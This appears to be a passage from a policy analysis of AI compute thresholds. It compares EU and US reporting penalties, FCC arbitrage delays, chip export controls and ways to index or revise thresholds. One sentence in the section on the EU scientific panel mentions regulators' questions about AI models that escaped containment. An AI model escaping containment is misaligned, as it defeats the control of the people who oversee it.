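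Chips that metered their own computation would give regulators a count that did not depend on the developer, and could do so without revealing the model's design or data. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging and they would not withstand deliberate tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions and another four years for enough of them to be in use. On that estimate, if chipmakers had started in April 2026, regulators could start relying on the meters sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

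### Penalties for a false figure

The rules allow a developer to report the lower of two defensible estimates, but knowingly reporting a false total is illegal, at least in the EU. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose the same fines for misleading answers to its questions or for failure to notify, and it can also have the model withdrawn from the market.

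California and New York forbid frontier developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and forbid large ones to mislead it about whether they follow their safety frameworks, but neither ban mentions compute. A false compute total would matter mainly because the developer had failed to publish a required document, and in both states the penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Legislators cut the maximum penalty in California's bill from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut both of New York's maximum penalties by 90 percent.

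The table compares the maximum penalties for two companies, treating a euro as a dollar.

| Rule | Annual revenue of $10 billion | Annual revenue of $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $300 million | $15 million |
| California | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None |

Lying about a total costs almost nothing in itself, so the deterrent is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose a false report saves a developer $3.4 million, the highest earlier estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's rules for a $20 million model. If the Commission imposed the maximum fine, the larger company would expect to lose money by lying if the chance of detection were above 1.1 percent, and the smaller one if it were above 23 percent. In California, a 10 percent chance of a $1 million penalty would deter only lies that save less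 than $100,000, leaving aside the damage to the company's reputation.

New York's oversight office could also ask large frontier developers for compute totals, because they must file a disclosure statement about their ownership and the office may decide what else the statement must contain. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education RAISE Act enters into force* gives the penalty for violating the filing rules as $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a year.

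The FCC also had to rely on figures that only the regulated company could calculate. In 2006, it required an officer of each calling-card company to certify two such figures, which the company had opposing incentives to misreport. Neither the European Commission's guidelines nor New York's reporting rules require an officer to certify a compute total. A regulator could look for a similar pair of figures, because a developer that wants its total to look small on a compute report may want its computing power to look large to investors. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips.

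## How long regulators take, and how AI thresholds can be revised

Evidence of arbitrage is useful only if the regulator acts on it, and the FCC often took years to act. The table gives dates for six of the telephone schemes, taken from the agency's orders and the court rulings on them. Each row starts with the event that made the scheme possible or with the first complaint or petition about it.

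| Scheme | Start or first complaint | First proposal or petition | Binding decision | Court outcome | Next workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for dial-up calls | February 1996 (the Act) | February 1999 | April 2001 | Sent back in 2002, upheld in 2010 | None documented |
| Long-distance calls over IP | 1999 (U S West) | October 2002 | April 2004 | Carriers sued over past charges | Calling cards that used IP, November 2004 |
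| Calling cards with advertisements | May 2003 | May 2003 | February 2005 | Upheld in 2006 | Cards with menus, November 2004 |
| Shared revenue from conference calls | 2007 (Qwest) | October 2007 | October 2011 | Upheld in 2014 | Intermediate carriers |
| Charges through intermediate carriers | October 2011 (previous rule) | June 2018 | September 2019 | Upheld in 2021 | Internet-voice companies |
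| Routes through internet-voice companies | April 2020 (AT&T and Verizon) | July 2022 | April 2023 | Ninth Circuit upheld the related Wide Voice order in 2023 | None documented |

| Scheme | Months from start to binding decision | Months from proposal to binding decision |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for dial-up calls | 62 | 26 |
| Long-distance calls over IP | About 60 | 18 |
| Calling cards with advertisements | 21 | 21 |
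| Shared revenue from conference calls | About 53 | 48 |
| Charges through intermediate carriers | 95 | 15 |
| Routes through internet-voice companies | 36 | 9 |

Two of the start dates make the FCC look slower than it was. Dial-up payments became a large problem only some time after the 1996 Act, and carriers needed time after October 2011 to move their schemes to intermediaries. Even so, most of the delay in the last two cases came before the FCC proposed anything (80 of the 95 months for intermediate carriers, and 27 of the 36 for internet-voice companies).

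Companies moved faster than regulators. AT&T asked the FCC to approve two new calling cards three months before the agency ruled against the old one. Wide Voice reorganised its business in the same year the FCC adopted the rule it was trying to escape.

Bill-and-keep has taken the longest. The FCC opened a proceeding on it in April 2001, adopted it as the goal in October 2011, and in February 2026 proposed to apply it to the remaining charges. If the agency finishes in time for the annual rate filing of July 2027, the last charge will reach zero in July 2029, 28 years after the first proposal.

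### Why the FCC was slow

A federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the important ones before it can adopt a binding rule. The FCC allowed 60 days for comments on its 2026 proposal and another 30 for replies. Those three months account for little of an eight-year delay. The 2023 order took only nine months from proposal to adoption, but it was a narrow order that extended existing tests to one more type of company. The FCC proposed to deal with conference calls in 2007 and settled the matter four years later, as part of a reform of the whole payment system.

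Court losses delayed the FCC further. The D.C. Circuit threw out the first dial-up ruling 13 months after the FCC issued it, and the agency needed another 13 months to write a replacement. Litigation over the replacement lasted almost nine years, although the price caps stayed in force.

The FCC also shared its powers with the states. After its 1999 ruling on dial-up calls, state commissions still decided whether carriers had to pay for them. The states also controlled in-state access charges, so until 2011 federal cuts did not apply to many of the highest rates.

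In 2001 the FCC put off bill-and-keep for dial-up calls because it wanted "a more complete record" first. It also preferred to reform every type of payment together. That was a sensible way to avoid moving arbitrage from one charge to another, but it tied an urgent problem to a much harder one for ten years.

The hardest obstacle was that many companies depended on the payments. Each time the FCC cut access charges, it compensated local carriers. Around 2000 it let them raise customers' monthly charges and draw more from the universal service fund, and in 2011 it created another fund. These trades made reform possible, but each left a new payment that somebody would later defend. The 2026 proposal has to deal with the 2011 fund as well as access charges.

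### Acting without a new rule

The FCC ruled on AT&T and Verizon's formal complaint about Wide Voice in five months, the limit that section 208 of the Communications Act sets for complaints about whether a carrier's charges or practices are lawful. Rulemaking has no general deadline. The FCC used its "just and reasonable" standard to stop Wide Voice 22 months before it adopted a rule that closed the gap for everyone.

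The order bound only Wide Voice. Other companies kept using internet-voice providers, and the FCC took 13 months after the order to propose a general rule. Enforcement also depended on a complaint from someone who was paying the charges. Enforcement and rulemaking worked best in sequence, because the case gave the FCC detailed findings about how the new scheme operated, which it then cited when it wrote the rule.

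### Chip export controls

US limits on selling AI chips to China have gone through a faster cycle. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for chips that met two thresholds, one for processing power and one of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 that had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

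The A800 escaped the rule because it fell short on one of two conditions, as carriers had escaped the FCC's 2011 test by ending their revenue-sharing agreements. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange condition. It now tested processing power, and processing power relative to chip size, so that a company could not escape by selling several small chips in place of a large one. Nvidia responded with the H20, which stayed below the new limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too.

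Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. The department raised this concern in its October 2023 rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The department therefore took 12 months to replace its measure, about 18 more to deal with the H20, and about 37 to act on rented chips. The first two are short by the FCC's standards, and the third is about as long as the FCC took over internet-voice companies. The department could move quickly partly because Congress exempted export controls from the usual notice-and-comment procedure, so it can put a rule into force and take comments afterwards. It also helped that chip specifications are public. The department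 could see the A800's data-exchange speed on a product sheet, but rented computing leaves much less evidence, which may be part of why the department took longest to act on it.

### Who can change an AI threshold

The AI laws differ in whether changing the number requires a new act of the legislature.

| Law or bill | Who can change the number | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A delegated act, which Parliament or the member states' governments can block within three months, extendable to six |
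| California SB 53 | State legislature | A new act, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act | State legislature | A new act |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | CAISI could require developers to limit the inputs they use | Agency decision |

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers a law has given it, so the EU does not have to reopen the AI Act. If neither Parliament nor the governments object, a new threshold could take effect three months after the Commission adopts it. That compares well with the FCC's quickest rule, but the Commission, like the FCC, can take as long as it likes before proposing a change.

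The Commission can revise its non-binding figures even faster, as it did when it raised the indicator for general-purpose models between the draft and final guidelines.

California's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. They will cover the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so the department can suggest changing the compute threshold or replacing compute as the measure. The legislature does not have to follow the recommendations. New York's legislature rewrote its definition about three months after the governor signed the original act, which shows that a statute can change quickly when the governor and legislative leaders have already agreed on the change.

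Designation lets the EU act on one model without changing the threshold, and an alert from the Act's scientific panel can start the process. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has since contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. At its November meeting, it was still working out the scope of its first projects.

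### The campaign to raise the EU's number

In January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold before the duties began that August (Bertuzzi and Comte 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). An unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked for 10^26 on the same timetable. By July, Germany was also pressing for a higher threshold, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission promised to brief governments in September (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*).

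In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change. The threshold remains 10^25 in December 2026, more than 22 months after France's request.

France and Germany wanted to reduce the burden on their own companies. A regulator short of staff has a separate reason to want a higher threshold. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10^25 operations, and 22 more that may have. The list stops in mid-2025, so the total is now higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff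 in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit stayed that size, each person would have three to eight models to follow.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would remove most models from the class. Epoch AI gives compute figures for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and only two of them, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. Most of the other 23 are now old and weak compared with the frontier, so dropping them would matter little. But the change would also exempt a model trained in 2027 with 5 × 10^25 operations, which could be far more capable than anything on the list because of better training methods.

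The industry submission also proposed a capability test as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. It conceded that relying fully on benchmarks gives little legal certainty, because models soon reach the top scores and developers keep replacing the tests. Making the test optional would add another problem, because a developer would choose whichever test of systemic risk its model passed more easily, much as mobile companies could choose whether to use the FCC's safe harbor.

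### What a delay does to a threshold

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, if frontier models use compute F today, they will use about F × 5^t in t years.

That rate may not last. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of past growth. If runs stopped getting longer, the fivefold rate would fall to 5^(2/3), or about 2.9 times a year, unless developers added chips faster.

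Prices for using models have fallen faster than compute has grown. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten a year. An older Epoch AI study found factors of 9 to 900, depending on the score, and Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is about 13. The table applies these rates to delays from the telephone record.

| Delay | Telephone example | Frontier compute, at 5 times a year | Frontier compute, at 2.9 times a year | Fall in price of a given score, at 13 times a year |
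|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2022 proposal to 2023 order | 3.3 times | 2.2 times | 7 times |
| 14 months | First complaint to Wide Voice order | 6.5 times | 3.5 times | 20 times |
| 3 years | First complaint to 2023 order | 125 times | 25 times | 2,200 times |
| 5 years | U S West's petition to IP ruling | 3,100 times | 210 times | 370,000 times |

The longer rows are illustrations rather than forecasts, since none of these rates is likely to hold for five years. The three-year row can be checked against growth since December 2023, when EU lawmakers agreed on their threshold. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra that month, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5 × 10^25 operations. The commentator's estimate for the largest 2026 models, 1.3 × 10^27, is 26 times as high, which is close to what the slower rate gives over three years.

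A regulator that takes three years to revise its threshold could be examining many models that are far from the frontier, while missing cheap models below the threshold that can do what frontier models did when the law passed.

### Fixed, indexed, relative and expiring thresholds

Legislators could reduce the damage from delay by writing the change into the rule.

| Type | How the number changes | How a developer could exploit it | Effect on legal certainty |
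|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Only when the regulator or legislature acts | Get more capability from fewer counted operations | High, until a revision |
| Indexed | By a published formula | Postpone a release until the next increase | High, if the formula stays the same |
| Relative | With the largest training runs | Benefit from a rival's larger or exaggerated total | Low, because rivals' totals are secret |
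| Expiring | The rule lapses unless someone renews it | Delay the renewal | Low near the expiry date |

The level of an indexed threshold depends heavily on the index. If the EU had tied its 10^25 threshold in December 2023 to chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI says has grown 49 percent a year, the threshold would now be about 3.3 × 10^25. If it had used frontier training compute, at fivefold growth a year, the threshold would be 1.25 × 10^27, and perhaps one or two models would exceed it. An index set from past growth can raise the threshold far too high when growth slows.

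Indexing also gives a developer a reason to wait. If the threshold rose from 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 on January 1, a developer with a finished model at 3 × 10^25 could hold it back from November to January and avoid the stricter duties. Regulators could prevent this by applying the threshold in force on the day training began, but a developer could still benefit from postponing the start of a run.

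A relative threshold covers the models closest to the frontier and moves as the frontier does. Epoch AI uses one in its database, which defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. The advantage of a relative threshold is that the regulator's workload stays stable. In the middle scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), 235 notable models exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, but only 11 a year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Both ranges are wide, from 61 to 528 models for the fixed threshold and from 3 to 56 a year for the relative one.

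If the threshold were a fraction of the largest training run, a developer would need to know what its rivals had done. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest known run, and that run used 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The threshold is then 1.3 × 10^26, and a developer at 2 × 10^26 is covered. If a rival announces a run of 4 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26 and the developer is no longer covered, though it has changed nothing. If the rival keeps the run secret, the developer stays covered. Outside estimates can't settle whether a developer is covered, because even the ones Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three.

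A regulator could remove most of this uncertainty by collecting developers' totals in confidence and publishing one number each year. The threshold would then stay fixed for 12 months at a time. Developers would be somewhat less able to plan runs longer than a year, and the number would be only as reliable as the totals they reported. Erben and colleagues propose something close to this for the EU, with regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

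Transformer suggested in 2024 that regulators test every model at a new scale for dangerous abilities and raise the threshold if they find none. Unlike a formula, this ties the threshold to evidence about risk. But developers would benefit from tests that found nothing, so someone else would have to run them, and the regulator could not raise the threshold until the tests were finished.

An expiry date puts pressure on a regulator, as the FCC's dial-up price caps show. The FCC meant the 2001 caps to last three years, but it wrote that the last cap would stay in place "until further Commission action (whichever is later)". That clause prevented a return to the old rates when the agency missed its own schedule. It also let the FCC go six years without giving a valid legal basis for the caps. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit threatened to let the caps lapse, and the agency produced a valid basis in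 four months.

The threat worked partly because the incumbents would have had to pay higher rates if the caps had lapsed. When an AI reporting rule lapses, no company loses money, and the companies it covers save money. An expiry date in an AI law would therefore put pressure on the regulator to act, but it would give no company a financial reason to help renew the rule.
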